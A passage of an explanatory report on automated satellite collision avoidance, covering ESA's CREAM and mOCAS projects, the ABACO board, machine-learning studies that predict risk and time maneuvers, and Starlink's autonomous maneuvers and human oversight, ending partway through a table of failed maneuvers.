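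An operator could exaggerate the burden of maneuvering its satellite to make others move instead. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, but they can be wasteful, for instance by making a satellite with almost no fuel move out of the way of one with plenty.

If an operator rejects the proposed solution, CREAM could refer the dispute to a mediation service, according to ESA's *CREAM* (2025). Mediation might not succeed before the last moment for a maneuver, so operators would need to agree beforehand on what happens in that case. CREAM also includes software that monitors how operators coordinate, which regulators could use to check whether operators follow the rules. According to ESA, governments hesitate to adopt traffic rules that operators lack the technology to follow, and operators have little reason to install that technology until the rules exist.

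In June 2026, a separate ESA-funded project was still developing software to choose between maneuvering, not maneuvering and waiting. *Collision avoidance decision making based on risk and consequence metrics* (Colombo, Ramírez Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that estimates both the probability of a collision and its consequences, including the debris it would create and the extra maneuvers it would force on other operators. The prototype recommends the option with the best expected outcome, so two conjunctions with the same collision probability could lead to different advice.

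### What ESA has tested

By August 2025, a ground prototype of CREAM could issue alerts, produce usable maneuver plans and support coordination between operators. GMV has since been combining the separate programs into one system. The next step is shadow operations, in which the software handles real conjunctions alongside an operator's normal process without controlling the satellite. Gugeanu's summary of a July 2026 talk still lists this step as future work.

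Testing in orbit is further off. *Advancing Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Cerrada, Cabral et al., 2025) proposes a small satellite, to be launched in 2028, that would try out both the ground software and an onboard system. Most of the experiments would run only in software, without the satellite carrying out the planned maneuver, and the other satellite in the negotiation tests would be simulated. This sensibly avoids creating a real danger, but it also limits what the mission could show about how the system performs in an actual conjunction.

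Another small satellite, GOMX-5, was ready for a launch planned for October 2026, according to ESA's *GOMX-5 integration is step towards safer seas and cleaner orbits* (2026). It is meant to validate concepts including automated collision avoidance. One key objective is to have its electric thruster working within 48 hours of launch, so that the satellite can avoid collisions almost from the start. This objective tests how soon the satellite can move, but not whether software can decide well when to move it.

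### mOCAS: deciding on the satellite

GMV is also designing a system for the spacecraft itself, the Modular and scalable Onboard Collision Avoidance System (mOCAS). It draws on two ESA-funded projects: ACTIVA, which develops methods for assessing risk and designing maneuvers, and OCAD, which adds sensors and radio links between satellites. Oliveira and colleagues compare four ways of dividing the work.

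| Option | Ground | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does all the planning | Carries out commands |
| 2 | Assesses the risk and uploads a maneuver | Makes a last check of whether the maneuver is still necessary |
| 3 | Assesses the risk and uploads several maneuvers | Makes a last check and combines the uploaded maneuvers |
| 4 | Screens the full catalog and uploads data on nearby objects | Assesses the risk, decides, and designs the maneuver |

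In options 2 and 3, a person can still approve the maneuvers before uploading them. Option 4 removes that step, so the satellite could maneuver fully autonomously.

Even so, mOCAS would depend heavily on the ground. Comparing a satellite's path with tens of thousands of objects takes too much computing for a small spacecraft, so the ground system does the main screening and uploads a "mini-catalog" of objects that may come near. It also sends atmospheric data and other information for predicting orbits. The satellite determines its own position with a satellite navigation receiver. If another operator has just moved a spacecraft and the catalog doesn't yet reflect the change, mOCAS may plan around that spacecraft's old orbit.

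The system waits as long as it safely can before designing a maneuver. Suppose the survey satellite needs a three-hour safety margin before Friday's noon encounter, and engineers have set mOCAS to start assessing the risk at twice that margin. It only monitors the fragment until 6 a.m., then recalculates the collision probability at regular intervals. If a maneuver still seems necessary at 9 a.m., it designs one and passes it to the satellite's control system. If the other object were a working satellite with the same equipment, the two would first coordinate by radio to determine which should move.

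A push made with three hours left, rather than the ten in the previous section's plan, has to be more than three times as strong to move the satellite the same distance along its path.

### A fast way to find the maneuver

An onboard computer needs a quick way to calculate collision probability. Oliveira and colleagues tested four quick methods on more than 1,000 conjunction data messages from ESA, using an established calculation as the reference. Two were accurate enough. The best matched the reference on whether each case was above the thresholds they considered, and was expected to take about 5 milliseconds on a processor suitable for spacecraft. This is good evidence that a satellite can do the arithmetic, but the test could not reveal errors in the tracking data because the method and the reference used the same messages.

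Politecnico di Milano supplies the methods for designing the maneuver. These methods express the miss distance in standard deviations instead of meters. In Wednesday's message for the survey satellite, the predicted miss was 600 meters along one axis and 20 meters along the other, with standard deviations of 200 and 50 meters. The squared distance is therefore 3² + 0.4², or 9.16. By the approximate formula in the first section, reducing the collision probability from 5 in 100,000 to 3 in a million requires a squared distance of about 14.8. The satellite could reach this by moving enough to increase the 600-meter miss to about 770 meters.

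The remaining question is in which direction to push. If δv is the change in velocity, the resulting shift at closest approach, again squared and measured in standard deviations, is

m² = δvᵀ A δv, where A = Tᵀ Bᵀ Q B T.

The matrix T converts the push into a change of position at the time of closest approach. B projects this change onto the plane perpendicular to the relative velocity, and Q scales it by the uncertainties. For a push of a given strength, m² is largest when the push points along the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue. Because A is a three-by-three matrix, a computer can find this direction almost instantly, without simulating thousands of possible burns.

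Engineers can add limits, for instance to keep an instrument pointed correctly during the burn. In one test in *Autonomous collision avoidance with operational constraints* (Polli, Gonzalo and Colombo, 2025), such a limit raised the required velocity change by 14 percent, from 1.43 to 1.63 meters per second. For weak electric thrusters, which must fire for hours, the software divides the burn into many short pushes and adds up their effects. It can exclude periods when the satellite is in Earth's shadow and lacks solar power.

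Polli and colleagues ran the method on 1,438 conjunctions with a target collision probability of 1 in 10 million. It found a solution every time, in at most 7 milliseconds for short burns. For electric thrusters, it took 2 milliseconds plus 14 milliseconds per orbit. Computing speed is therefore unlikely to prevent satellites from planning their own maneuvers.

New dangers created by a maneuver are harder to handle. After designing a maneuver, mOCAS checks the new path against the mini-catalog. If a new danger comes after the original encounter, the software can plan a second maneuver. If it comes before, the simplified methods cannot solve both problems together, and the satellite needs help from the ground, which might come too late with only a few hours left.

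### Can anyone stop it?

Once mOCAS has designed a maneuver onboard, people on the ground cannot override it. Oliveira and colleagues considered letting people check the maneuver first but ruled it out because they thought waiting for ground contact and then a human decision would take nearly as much time and effort as planning everything on the ground. People could influence the maneuver only beforehand, through the thresholds, other settings and data they upload.

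Satellite operators seem to want more control than that. When Cerrada and colleagues surveyed them for the proposed 2028 mission, which GMV also leads, the operators stressed that they need a fast and reliable way to abort automatically planned maneuvers. The team concluded that a communications link for this was indispensable and added a terminal that can receive commands through the Iridium satellites when no ground station is in view.

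The case against human checks is strongest when a person must approve every maneuver, because the satellite has to wait for an answer. A right to abort causes less delay, because the satellite goes ahead unless somebody objects and only needs to send its plan early enough for someone to review it. But the right to abort protects against bad maneuvers only if a reviewer is available and has information that the satellite lacks.

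Software can provide another check. For an earlier experiment, *On-board Collision Avoidance Applications Based on Machine Learning and Analytical Methods* (Gonzalo and Colombo, 2021) proposed a supervision program that verifies whether each maneuver stays within preset limits. The satellite's main computer would keep final authority. The check could stop a burn that is far too strong, but probably not one that is within the limits but based on wrong data.

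As of 2025, mOCAS was a proposed architecture, and its designers were still choosing some of its components. It had not flown.

### Spotting fragments from the satellite

A system that depends on an uploaded catalog cannot avoid objects missing from it. The OCAD project is therefore studying whether a satellite could detect approaching objects itself. The engineers chose a camera over radar, mainly because radar needs too much power.

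The preliminary results are more promising for geostationary orbit, where objects pass each other slowly. The camera can use longer exposures there, and Earth in the background causes fewer problems. In low orbit, a camera that spotted a fragment 1,000 kilometers away would give the satellite only about 100 seconds to respond. Moving 100 meters in that time requires a velocity change of at least 1 meter per second, a hundred times that of the survey satellite's planned burn. The software would first have to determine the fragment's path accurately enough to choose a direction.

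Cameras could be more useful for objects that will come close again. A satellite might add a newly seen fragment to its mini-catalog, or use observations to reduce the uncertainty about a known one. *OCAD* (Forte, 2026) describes a planned payload of less than 10 kilograms that would do both and exchange orbit predictions with similarly equipped satellites nearby. In July 2026 the team was still building a testbed and had not yet established how much the camera would help.

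### ABACO: go ahead unless someone objects

The Italian Space Agency has funded ABACO, an electronics board that leaves operators a veto. The University of Bologna and the company SpaceDyS developed the board, which combines the satellite's own navigation measurements with warnings sent from the ground. *ABACO, An Autonomous Board for Avoiding Collisions* (Modenini, Curzi and colleagues, 2023) explains how it works.

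Ground control uploads a conjunction data message about the approaching object. ABACO calculates the satellite's own orbit from GPS and Galileo signals and uses both sets of data to assess the risk. If the risk is too high, it drafts a maneuver about a day before closest approach and sends it to the ground. Operators can accept or decline the maneuver but cannot alter it. Unless they send an abort command by about four orbits before closest approach, ABACO updates the maneuver with the latest data and carries it out.

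Suppose the survey satellite carries ABACO, and Thursday's tracking has raised the collision probability to 1.6%. The board can send its draft as early as noon on Thursday. The operator then has until about 5:30 on Friday morning to contact other operators or abort. After that, the satellite acts on its own.

The final update may cause problems because ABACO can then execute a different maneuver from the one people reviewed. Other operators may also have screened their satellites against the earlier version. With about six and a half hours left, the military's current screening cycle could not reliably check the new maneuver in time, but a service that returns results within minutes could.

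Modenini and colleagues estimated how many maneuvers the wait would avoid by comparing decisions made 12 hours and 8 hours before closest approach, using data from ESA's 2019 machine learning competition. The later decision would have avoided up to about 13 percent of the maneuvers, depending on the threshold. They counted only conjunctions in which the newer data had improved the estimate of the satellite's own orbit and not the other object's, because ABACO's navigation can improve only the satellite's.

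That limits how much onboard navigation can help. If the fragment's position is uncertain by 200 meters and the satellite's by 10 meters, the combined uncertainty is √(200² + 10²), or about 200.25 meters. Knowing the satellite's position perfectly would reduce it by only about 25 centimeters. Onboard navigation helps more when the other object is a well-tracked satellite, or when the satellite's own path is hard to predict, for example at low altitudes where air drag varies.

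ABACO also has to make sure that its maneuver does not bring the spacecraft close to another object. It stores public orbit data for up to 100 nearby objects, but predictions from these data can be wrong by tens of kilometers after a few days. A small neural network corrects part of the error. In tests, the remaining uncertainty was below about 10 kilometers for predictions two days ahead, but the estimates of that uncertainty were unrealistic. The designers therefore use this method only to check for new conjunctions after a maneuver. If it misses one, they expect a later warning from the ground to let ABACO respond.

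In 2023, ABACO was a laboratory prototype not built to withstand space. Preliminary tests suggested that its small processors could handle the calculations. The team planned further tests for that fall, including a complete simulated conjunction in which the satellite would have to avoid the approaching object and stay more than 10 kilometers from all other nearby objects.

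## Machine learning to predict risk and time the decision

ABACO's designers tested it on data from a 2019 ESA competition. The competition examined whether machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples, could predict how a collision risk will develop. Good predictions would save work and fuel. If the survey satellite's team knew on Wednesday what the last warning before Friday's encounter would show, it could avoid preparing maneuvers that it would later cancel, and perform the necessary ones earlier with weaker burns. So far, learned models have done little better than a forecast that the risk will stay the same. Studies in which software also chooses when or how to maneuver rely on simplified models and simulations.

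### ESA's 2019 competition

ESA released 199,082 conjunction data messages that its Space Debris Office had collected between 2015 and 2019, covering 15,321 conjunctions. Uriot, Abay and colleagues (2020) describe the competition's design and results in *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge*. If a satellite had maneuvered, the organizers deleted the messages from before the burn, because the burn's effect could not have been predicted from them.

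For each test case, contestants saw only the messages issued at least two days before closest approach. They had to predict the collision probability in the final message, which came within the last day. Over two months, 96 teams submitted 862 entries.

The organizers called a conjunction high-risk if its final collision probability was at least 1 in a million. The score combined two measures. One was the mean squared error on high-risk conjunctions, on a logarithmic scale where a forecast ten times too high or too low has an error of 1. The other was how well the entry separated high-risk from low-risk cases:

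F2 = 5pq/(4p + q),

where p is the share of high-risk forecasts that proved correct and q the share of high-risk conjunctions that the entry caught. The formula gives q more weight because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Dividing the error by F2 gave the score, and the lowest score won.

For comparison, the organizers scored a simple forecast that repeats the latest known collision probability. For the survey satellite, the forecast for Friday would be Wednesday's value of 5 in 100,000. If the final value were 1.6 in 100, the forecast would be in the right category but have a squared error of about 6.3. If the final value were 2 in 10 billion, the forecast would be a false alarm.

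| Entry | Score (lower is better) | Squared error, high-risk cases | F2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the latest value | 0.694 | 0.513 | 0.739 |
| First place | 0.556 | 0.407 | 0.733 |
| Second place | 0.571 | 0.437 | 0.765 |
| Third place | 0.585 | 0.441 | 0.753 |

Only 12 teams beat the simple forecast. The winner's score was 20 percent lower than the forecast's, because its typical error on high-risk cases was a factor of about four, compared with about five for the forecast. But the winner was slightly worse at separating high-risk from low-risk cases, and that ability matters more to an operator deciding which cases an analyst should examine.

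The winning method was also mostly a set of handwritten rules. The team first tried automated machine learning, which did well on the training data but poorly on the test. The team then noticed that many of the high-risk cases the simple forecast missed had been just below the 1-in-a-million line two days earlier. Its rules raised such forecasts above the line and lowered others, for example if the predicted miss distance was more than 30 kilometers. These rules suited one particular test set and would have been poor general advice. When Uriot and colleagues tried them on 505 other random divisions of the data, the average F2 was 14 percent worse than that of the simple forecast.

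### Too few dangerous cases

Of the 15,321 conjunctions, 515 ended with a collision probability of 1 in a million or higher, and only 30 reached 1 in 10,000, the usual maneuver threshold. Software that called every conjunction low-risk would be right 97 percent of the time but miss all 515 riskier ones. A model trained to maximize accuracy can easily end up giving this useless answer.

Rare cases also make scoring difficult. Only 216 high-risk conjunctions had messages at the right times for the test. To make the scores meaningful, the organizers put 150 of them in the test set and left 66 for training. High-risk cases were therefore almost nine times as common in the test set as among comparable training cases, so a model that had correctly learned how rare they were in training would give too few warnings in the test. Many teams found that their training results did not carry over to the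 test set. In a survey of 22 teams, 30 percent, including the winner, said they had used trial and error to find out which test cases were high-risk.

All top ten entries missed the same 11 high-risk conjunctions. In these cases the collision probability jumped from very low to high in the last two days without any earlier trend, and the tracking was unusually uncertain. A forecast would have been most valuable in these cases, but the early messages may not have contained the information needed to make one.

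After the competition, Uriot and colleagues ran a fairer test, with the same share of high-risk cases in training and testing. Across 505 divisions of the data, models built from decision trees reached an average F2 of 0.607, compared with 0.600 for the simple forecast, a gain of 1.3 percent. They consider even this gain potentially transformative, given what satellites cost. The difference is statistically solid, but the test counted cases as high-risk at a threshold 100 times lower than the usual one for maneuvers, so it is weak evidence that the models would help operators make better decisions about maneuvers.

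Another problem is that the models learned to predict a later calculation, which can itself be misleading. If an object remains poorly tracked to the end, dilution can make its final collision probability very low. The conjunction is then labeled low-risk in the dataset, and a model trained on that data learns to predict the same misleadingly low risk two days earlier.

### Predicting the next message

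A more recent model is designed to predict only one message ahead. In *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model*, Tok, Yağlıoğlu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on real warnings handled by the Turkish space institute TÜBİTAK UZAY. They wanted to give satellites with weak electric thrusters more time to maneuver.

The network receives 44 values from each message, including the recent trend in collision probability, and estimates the probability in the next message. The team tested it on 133 conjunctions not used in training. It correctly flagged 13 of the 16 with a collision probability of at least 1 in a million, and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 117. With so few risky cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 57 and 93 percent.

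Some individual forecasts were very close. In one case, however, the network predicted a risk of about 2 in 100,000 and the next message gave 1.2 in 10,000. Tok and colleagues regard this as a slight underestimate that preserves the general level of risk. But the forecast was below the threshold operators usually use, while the real value was above it.

The study does not compare the network with a forecast that repeats the latest value, so readers cannot tell how much the network adds. Predicting the next message should also be easier than predicting the final one from two days away, which may be why the network's F2 of 0.793 looks better than the competition's results.

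### Moving early or waiting

Uriot and colleagues suspected that the latest message contains nearly everything useful for predicting the next one. Mathematicians call a process with this property a Markov process. If someone can influence the process by choosing actions that carry penalties, it becomes a Markov decision process.

*A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the choice between moving early and waiting. The model covers a week in 21 steps of about eight hours, the usual interval between messages. Its state consists of the predicted miss distance, the uncertainty of the debris's position along its path, and whether the satellite has already started a maneuver. At each step, the software can either maneuver or wait for the next message. Between steps, the miss distance and the uncertainty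 change by random percentages that follow patterns in ESA's competition data.

The software tries to minimize the expected value of

total cost = η · fuel cost + (1 − η) · risk cost,

where η, between 0 and 1, sets how much fuel matters. In the standard setting it is 0.25. The risk cost is 1 if the collision probability is above the threshold at the end and −1 if it is not. The fuel cost is larger for later maneuvers.

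A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Here the policy is a neural network that takes the state and the time left and gives a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning trains the network on many simulated conjunctions, gradually making actions that led to low penalties more likely.

A burn at noon on Wednesday, 48 hours before the survey satellite's encounter, needs half as much fuel as one at noon on Thursday, according to the formula given earlier for the shift along the path. If Wednesday's burn takes an amount f, and P is the chance that a maneuver will still be necessary on Thursday, then waiting uses 2Pf on average. Moving early therefore saves fuel only if P is more than one half. Aqua's record suggests that P is normally far lower. A good policy would have to recognize the exceptions early, and the competition showed that this is difficult.

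Ferrara and colleagues compared their policy with a fixed cutoff that decides 24 hours before closest approach.

| Conjunctions | Policy | Total propellant | Propellant per maneuver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Learned | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g |
| Simulated | 24-hour cutoff | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g |
| Historical | Learned | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g |
| Historical | 24-hour cutoff | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g |

On the historical warnings, the learned policy used a third less propellant per maneuver than the cutoff but more in total. Dividing the totals by the averages gives roughly 225 maneuvers for the learned policy and 130 for the cutoff. The extra maneuvers would also interrupt the satellite's work and require more screening and coordination, and the model includes no penalty for any of this. Ferrara and colleagues argue that using less propellant per maneuver would help large constellations most, but a fleet operator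 has to supply the total, which was higher under the learned policy.

The effect on safety is unclear. The study's abstract describes the learned policy as at least as safe as the cutoff on both simulated and historical conjunctions. But the results by level of risk cover only simulated conjunctions, and they are less favorable. With the standard settings, more than 80 percent of both policies' maneuvers were for high-risk conjunctions, and the cutoff made fewer unnecessary maneuvers. In tests with more varied conditions, the learned policy maneuvered less often than the cutoff when the risk was high and more often when it was low. For the historical conjunctions, the study reports propellant use but not how many dangerous conjunctions each policy left without a maneuver.

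The model also assumes that a satellite can leave its normal position for long periods and that its new path creates no new conjunctions, and both assumptions favor moving early.

### Learning to steer in the last minute

Reinforcement learning can also choose the burn itself. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (Luna, Ortiz Couder and Vargas-Acosta, 2026) presents a policy trained to set the direction and strength of a satellite's thrust every second. In 1,000 simulated encounters in geostationary orbit, the policy avoided a collision 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for a rule-based controller and 27.5 percent for a planner based on classical orbital mechanics.

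The policy achieved this with very large burns. On average, it changed the satellite's velocity by 888 meters per second, almost 90,000 times as much as the survey satellite's planned push, and used 254 kilograms of fuel, compared with about 4 kilograms for the classical planner. In five encounters it ran out of fuel. Because the difference in fuel use is so large, the test cannot show whether the learned policy made better decisions or just pushed much harder. Luna and colleagues attribute the high consumption to a training reward that overemphasized avoiding collisions, and they plan to test against more modern methods.

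The simulation also leaves out most of what makes real decisions difficult. The policy is given the exact position of every piece of debris, so there is no covariance and no reason to wait for better tracking. The thrust model omits the time a satellite needs to turn and the limits on when it can burn. The simulation has no communication delays and no safety limits on commands. If the satellite did nothing, it collided after about 64 seconds on average, whereas operators usually have days of warning. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether software could replace the team that decides whether to maneuver.

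### Ranking warnings or firing thrusters

Ferrara and colleagues' policy could advise a mission manager or send its output straight to the thrusters. The calculation is the same either way, but letting the policy fire the thrusters requires much stronger evidence.

A model that ranks warnings should beat the simple forecast on new conjunctions from the operator's own satellites, using the operator's maneuver threshold. The most important measure is how many dangerous cases the model ranks too low, because a busy analyst may never look at them. Keeping the existing threshold alarm alongside the model would limit the harm from these errors.

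Even this evidence takes time to collect. If a model caught all 300 dangerous conjunctions in a test, an operator could be about 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. ESA's dataset, from more than four years of operations, has only 30 conjunctions with a final collision probability of 1 in 10,000 or higher. At that rate, collecting 300 would take over 40 years, though large fleets or operators who pooled their data could collect them much sooner.

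Developers of a model that triggers burns would have to test not only its forecasts but the whole chain, including outdated messages, weak thrusters, new conjunctions after the burn and other satellites that move at the same time. Average results can hide a disastrous decision. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy*, point out that training a policy to stay within a limit on average does not stop it from breaking the limit in an individual case. They recommend reporting violations for each run as well as averages. A sensible next step would be shadow operations like those planned for CREAM, followed by real maneuvers within fixed limits that separate software enforces.

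None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 reports that an operator uses a learned model to decide on real avoidance maneuvers. Lu and colleagues reviewed 203 papers on reinforcement learning for space missions of all kinds and found that most of the evidence still comes from simulation. AutoCA, the part of CREAM that uses machine learning, had not yet started its shadow operations in July 2026. Starlink's autonomous maneuvers follow rules that engineers wrote in advance.

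## Starlink: satellites that maneuver without individual approval

Starlink satellites performed 207,152 avoidance maneuvers between December 1, 2025, and May 31, 2026, without a person approving each one. SpaceX (2026) reported this figure on July 1 to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses the fleet. By comparison, ESA performed 28 avoidance maneuvers in all of 2018.

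Starlink probably performs most of the world's avoidance maneuvers, but nobody can calculate the exact share, because few other operators have to publish their numbers.

### How a satellite plans its own path

*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that includes engineers from NASA and SpaceX, describes how Starlink satellites maneuver. SpaceX gives each satellite a route and limits, and the satellite calculates the burns. After launch into a low orbit, it follows a master trajectory, an uploaded path to its working altitude. There it must stay inside a control box, a small region that fixes its place relative to the rest of the fleet. Whenever it drifts too far, it plans a correction. SpaceX has made the boxes smaller over time, so many satellites now fire their thrusters daily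 just to stay in position.

A satellite that plans its own burns also needs data on nearby objects. When SpaceX began launching Starlink, it had no way to get a planned burn screened within minutes, so it had the military screen a very large volume around each satellite. The resulting conjunction data messages cover objects that will pass close to the satellite's planned path and objects it might approach if it maneuvered. SpaceX uploads the messages so the satellite can test possible burns against them without contacting the ground. ESA's proposed mOCAS would use its uploaded mini-catalog in much the same way.

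About every ten minutes, the onboard software recalculates the satellite's position and predicted path. It checks whether the satellite will stay on its master trajectory or in its box over the next 48 hours, and plans burns if it will not. Then it compares the resulting path with the objects in the messages. If a collision probability is too high, the software changes the path and checks again until the path is safe enough. The satellite sends the new plan to the ground at the next reasonable opportunity.

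The routine steering software and the collision avoidance software can both change the plan. Routine steering can change only burns that are more than 12 hours away, or more than 3 hours away if the satellite is climbing or descending. After that, only collision avoidance can make changes. A satellite at its working altitude typically performs a burn within about five hours of finalizing the plan, and a climbing or descending one within about an hour.

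A burn can lead the satellite into a new conjunction more than 12 hours later, beyond the period the software considers. SpaceX accepts that the satellite will then have to maneuver again, so some of its avoidance maneuvers are probably the result of earlier ones.

If the survey satellite followed Starlink's rules, its encounter with the rocket fragment would enter the 48-hour window at noon on Wednesday, with a collision probability of 5 in 100,000. Starlink's threshold is 3 in 10 million, so the software would begin planning an avoidance maneuver at once. If the satellite had not yet made the burn by Thursday evening, when better tracking reduced the probability to 2 in 10 billion, the software could cancel it. If the probability had instead risen to 1.6 in 100, the satellite would have made the burn without a meeting to approve it.

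Starlink's automation speeds up decisions but does not improve tracking. By Friday noon, the software would have repeated its calculation 288 times, but the satellite would have received only about six sets of new data on the fragment, because the military screens every eight hours. Between updates, the satellite could refine only the estimate of its own position.

These timings date from 2023. SpaceX has since lowered the threshold and introduced its Stargaze tracking service, and it may have changed the timings too. But the satellites still depend on outside warnings. In three cases in the latest reporting period, an outage of space-track.org kept a message from arriving in time for a satellite to maneuver.

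Starlink's collision-avoidance software repeats a calculation and applies limits that engineers have set. The method that Hejduk and colleagues describe does not require machine learning, although Pultarova (2024), in *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months*, calls the system "onboard AI."

### What people still decide

People at SpaceX write the software, set the threshold and plan the master trajectories and control boxes. They also handle exceptions and decide when to retire a satellite. Starlink's page for other satellite operators lists a phone line staffed 24 hours a day and an email address for urgent cases, which pages the collision avoidance team.

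Unless someone intervenes, the Starlink satellite is responsible for moving, according to a SpaceX presentation quoted by the enthusiast site Tesmanian. Another operator can ask to move its own satellite instead, but this is rare and happened five times in the six months to May 2021, according to Communications Daily's *SpaceX Reports 2,219 Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (2021). In the latest period, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times outside standing agreements.

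The presentation describes people as having "an oversight role." The fleet currently averages one maneuver every 76 seconds, so a small team can't examine each one beforehand. People can supervise the whole system and look into unusual cases.

Analysts at NASA and ESA spend much of their time judging whether the tracking data are good enough to act on. Starlink has no such analyst and largely makes up for this with a very conservative threshold for maneuvering. Hejduk and colleagues consider the uploaded data adequate for avoiding debris, despite the delays, if the threshold is conservative.

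The table of tracking quality in the first section shows the effect. Its four rows describe the same predicted miss with increasingly poor tracking. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would move the satellite only in the third case. With a threshold of 3 in 10 million, the operator would also move it in the second and fourth cases. The fourth is a case of dilution, in which the usual threshold would not trigger a maneuver.

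The drawback is a large maneuver that is almost certainly unnecessary. In the last row, the satellite would have to shift its path by about 2.7 kilometers, even in the most favorable direction, to bring the calculated collision probability below 3 in 10 million. An analyst would probably request more tracking before moving the satellite. In Pultarova's (2026) *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, Tommaso Sgobba, director of the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, says satellites are often "dodging ghosts," which wastes fuel and shortens their working lives.

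### Why the maneuver count keeps rising

SpaceX has published its maneuver counts every six months for years, but it has tightened its threshold twice. The table leaves out the year from June 2021 to May 2022.

| Period | Avoidance maneuvers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to May 2021 | 2,219 | 1 in 100,000 |
| June to November 2022 | 13,612 | 1 in 100,000 |
| December 2022 to May 2023 | 25,299 | 1 in 100,000 |
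| June to November 2023 | 24,410 | 1 in 100,000 |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | nearly 50,000 | 1 in a million |
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 | 1 in a million |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 | lowered again |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 | 3 in 10 million |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 | 3 in 10 million |

These numbers are not counts of near misses. If 10 million satellites each faced an encounter exactly at the current threshold and none moved, about three would be hit. SpaceX also uses rules based on miss distance, so satellites may sometimes maneuver when the probability is even lower.

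The maneuver counts are also a poor measure of traffic. Pultarova reported in *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites* that the number of maneuvers stayed nearly level in 2023, even though the fleet grew by about 1,000 satellites in six months. The number of maneuvers doubled the following year. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics who studies large constellations, attributed most of the increase to the stricter threshold. He estimated that the satellites would have made about 25,000 maneuvers under the old threshold, roughly the same as before.

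The count then almost tripled in early 2025, as Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) also reports. De Selding (2025) notes in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX had lowered its threshold again, which makes it hard to draw conclusions about conditions in orbit. Threshold changes also make the count hard to forecast. In 2024, Lewis expected 80,000 maneuvers per half-year by 2027, and SpaceX passed that figure within a year.

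The most recent increase is more informative because the stated threshold did not change. The threshold was already 3 in 10 million in the second half of 2025, according to a later article by de Selding, which Altagrove reproduces in full. Maneuvers rose 39 percent in the next half-year, while the fleet grew from more than 9,000 satellites to more than 10,000. Sgobba notes that doubling the number of satellites at one altitude roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet. By that rule, growth from 9,000 to 10,000 satellites would increase the number of pairs by about 23 percent, so fleet growth probably does not explain the whole rise in maneuvers.

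SpaceX had also planned to lower 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometers during 2026, which would take them across other orbits. Other operators were launching more satellites too. SpaceX may also have adjusted its miss-distance rules, which would affect the count even if the published threshold stayed the same.

A few satellites that repeatedly cross Starlink's orbits can also account for many maneuvers. In the latest period, the ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often were all satellites, and together they led to 13,541 maneuvers, 6.5 percent of the total. A Chinese satellite topped the list with 1,809, about ten a day. In late 2022, the largest source was debris from Cosmos 1408, a satellite that Russia had destroyed in a weapons test a year earlier. According to SpaceX (2022), the debris caused almost 1,700 of that half-year's 13,612 maneuvers.

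### Could people approve every maneuver?

SpaceX's 207,152 maneuvers in 182 days average about 1,138 a day. If a person spent ten minutes approving each one, the work would take about 190 staff hours a day, or 24 eight-hour shifts, with about eight people on duty at any time. Allowing for days off, the company would need at least 33 people.

Having people review each Starlink maneuver for ten minutes would be expensive but feasible for a company with more than 10,000 satellites. However, ESA's analysts often spent hours on a single serious alert, and at two hours per maneuver, SpaceX would need about 400 reviewers. With only ten minutes, reviewers would probably approve nearly everything the software proposed, so their approval would add little safety.

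Automation also partly explains the number of maneuvers. NASA's handbook notes that an operator's threshold depends on how much risk it accepts and how many conjunctions it can handle. SpaceX can use such a low threshold because an extra maneuver takes almost no staff time. If people had to approve each one, the company could choose a higher threshold and make fewer maneuvers.

Lewis's estimate for 2024 gives a rough idea of how many fewer. A threshold ten times stricter about doubled the count. The usual threshold of 1 in 10,000 is about 333 times higher than Starlink's, or 2.52 powers of ten. If the same ratio held over the whole range, the number of maneuvers per half-year would fall to about

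207,152 / 2^2.52 ≈ 36,000.

That is about 200 a day, or 33 hours of work at ten minutes each, which four or five people on duty each day could do. This estimate extrapolates from a single comparison to a much wider range, so the real number could be quite different. But it shows that the 190 hours depend as much on SpaceX's choice of threshold as on the size of its fleet.

Raising the threshold would add risk. Under this estimate, satellites would not maneuver for about 171,000 conjunctions per half-year. If those conjunctions had an average collision probability of 1 in a million, the expected rate would be about one collision every three years. An operator whose satellites rarely face a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 can accept that threshold much more easily than an operator with 10,000 satellites, because small risks add up across a fleet.

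Lewis applies the same reasoning to the risk that remains after a maneuver. He estimates this risk at about 1 in a million per maneuver and expects Starlink to pass a million maneuvers in total as early as June 2027. The chance of at least one collision over a million maneuvers would then be about 63 percent. His estimate looks high, since satellites that maneuver when the collision risk reaches 3 in 10 million should normally end up below that level. But even with a remaining risk of 3 in 10 million per maneuver, the chance would be about 26 percent.

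SpaceX could also let the software handle low-risk conjunctions and ask a person to approve maneuvers when the collision probability is above 1 in 10,000. But if nobody answered, the satellite would stay on course in the most dangerous cases. Letting operators object to a planned maneuver, as ABACO does, would work better here, because the satellite would move if nobody responded.

Automation lets SpaceX act on risks that other operators would ignore but that matter for a fleet this large. This is a better justification for automation than a shortage of staff.

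### When a satellite fails to reduce the risk

SpaceX also has to report when a satellite fails to reduce the collision risk to its target by maneuvering. There were 22 such cases in the latest period.

| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking of the other object | 12 |
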